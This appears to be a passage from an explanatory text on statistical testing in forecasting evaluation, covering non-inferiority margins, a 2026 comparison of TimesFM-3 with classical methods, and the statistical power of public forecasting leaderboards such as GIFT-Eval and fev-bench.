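The guardrail test has to show that the loss is small, not just fail to find one. Suppose the supplier will accept an RMSE up to 0.02 GW higher, and A's is 0.01 GW higher in the test. If the standard error is 0.004 GW, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the loss is 0.017 GW, so A passes even though the loss is statistically significant. If the standard error is 0.01 GW, the bound is 0.026 GW and A fails. A rule that required only "no significant loss" would reverse both decisions, and it would be easiest to pass with very little data.

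Margins also help with large collections of series. Corani and colleagues observe that tiny differences tend to be significant under the Diebold–Mariano test in large datasets, and suggest Bayesian tests of whether a difference is big enough to matter. Dependence between series may explain part of the problem. For example, the 30,490 series in the M5 test set all cover the same 28 days.

### The TimesFM-3 comparison

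In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) compared TimesFM-3, a pre-trained model Google released in August 2026, with five classical methods. To rule out leakage from pre-training, they simulated 7,200 new series from nine known processes at four lengths, with 200 for each combination of process and length. They settled on the tests before producing any forecasts.

TimesFM-3 was compared with each classical method in 108 paired Wilcoxon tests on MASE, one for each of 36 combinations of process and length at each of three ranges of horizons. A Benjamini–Hochberg correction was applied within each group of 108. Over the full 12-step horizon, 132 of 180 comparisons were significant, and 113 of those favoured TimesFM-3. At a false discovery rate of 5%, about six or seven of the 132 might be false positives. Correcting all the tests as one group changed the counts by at most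 two. TimesFM-3 clearly beat every method except AutoARIMA, which selects an autoregressive model automatically. Against AutoARIMA it had 11 significant wins and 9 losses.

Ebrahim and colleagues didn't use the Diebold–Mariano test. Their simulated series are independent of each other, so there is no serial correlation to correct for. They had planned to use the test on 1,000 real monthly series from the M4 competition, but each had at most three forecast origins, which leaves the test almost no power on any one series. They recorded the change, averaged each series' errors over its origins, and treated the series as independent units. TimesFM-3's mean MASE was 0.914 and AutoARIMA's was 0.923, and the difference wasn't significant (adjusted p = 0.27).

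Treating the series as independent is reasonable for the simulated ones but less secure for the real ones. If common shocks gave the differences an average correlation of 0.01, 1,000 series would estimate the mean difference about as precisely as 91 independent ones. The problem is worse in the test on 101 American macroeconomic series, where every forecast covers the same 18 months from one origin. With a single origin, the test can't measure how much the result would vary between periods, however many series it includes.

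The choice of test and measure mattered most for intermittent demand, where about 70% of the values were zero. Against a forecast that repeats the last value, a t-test favoured TimesFM-3 at every length, but the Wilcoxon test found no difference. TimesFM-3 was slightly worse on about two thirds of the series and much better on a minority. It also beat the classical methods on MASE but lost to them on RMSSE, because its point forecast was a median close to zero. Always forecasting zero gave an even lower MASE. When Ebrahim and colleagues instead used the mean of TimesFM-3's nine quantiles as the point forecast, its RMSSE matched that of the best specialised methods. MASE therefore cannot replace scaled RMSE when outcomes are skewed.

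### What forecasting benchmarks publish

None of the 12 benchmarks that Wen and colleagues surveyed reports log-likelihood, and only three report RMSE. MASE is the usual measure for point forecasts. The table covers five public leaderboards. Its last column shows the smallest difference that each leaderboard's data could detect with 80% power, divided by the median gap between adjacent entries in its top ten. Sikder and Pillutla calculated these ratios between September and November 2026.

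| Leaderboard | Measures | Published uncertainty | Detectable difference ÷ typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIFT-Eval | MASE, CRPS | None | 7.5 |
| fev-bench | MASE, scaled quantile loss | Intervals for each pair of models | 3.6 |
| TIME | MASE, CRPS | None | 11 |
| BOOM | MASE, CRPS | None | 0.63, or 2.0 if grouped by domain |
| TS-Arena | MASE | Intervals for ratings | Not calculated |

A ratio above 1 means that a typical step in the ranking is too small for the data to confirm. Confirming GIFT-Eval's median gap would take about 48 times as many datasets. BOOM does better because it has 2,554 series, but only if the series are independent. When Sikder and Pillutla grouped them into 23 domains, five neighbouring pairs differed significantly, down from nine.

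fev-bench comes closest to the methods described here. Shchur and colleagues average each model's errors over up to 20 windows per task and replace failed forecasts with those of a simple seasonal method. They then resample the tasks 1,000 times, keeping all the models' results on a task together. They publish intervals for the share of tasks that one model wins against another and for its average reduction in error. The intervals may be somewhat too narrow, because the resampling treats the 100 tasks as independent and Sikder and Pillutla count only 39 families of datasets behind them.

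Publishing two measures matters because they can rank the same models very differently. On Wen and colleagues' live benchmark, TimesFM-2.5 had the best average RMSE rank of 12 models (3.3) but one of the worst average CRPS ranks (9.2). They attribute the poor CRPS ranks of several models to changing conditions. The way the benchmark converts each model's output into quantiles could also contribute, but one month of results from ten datasets is too little to determine the cause.

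Some differences between evaluations don't appear in any standard error because they affect every dataset in the same way. Sikder and Pillutla reran four pre-trained models on 70 of GIFT-Eval's combinations with only the latest 512 observations instead of the longer history specified in each model's documentation. TimesFM-2.5's error rose by 15.3%, more than the 11.8% gap between first and tenth place. None of the leaderboards they examined records how much history a model received.
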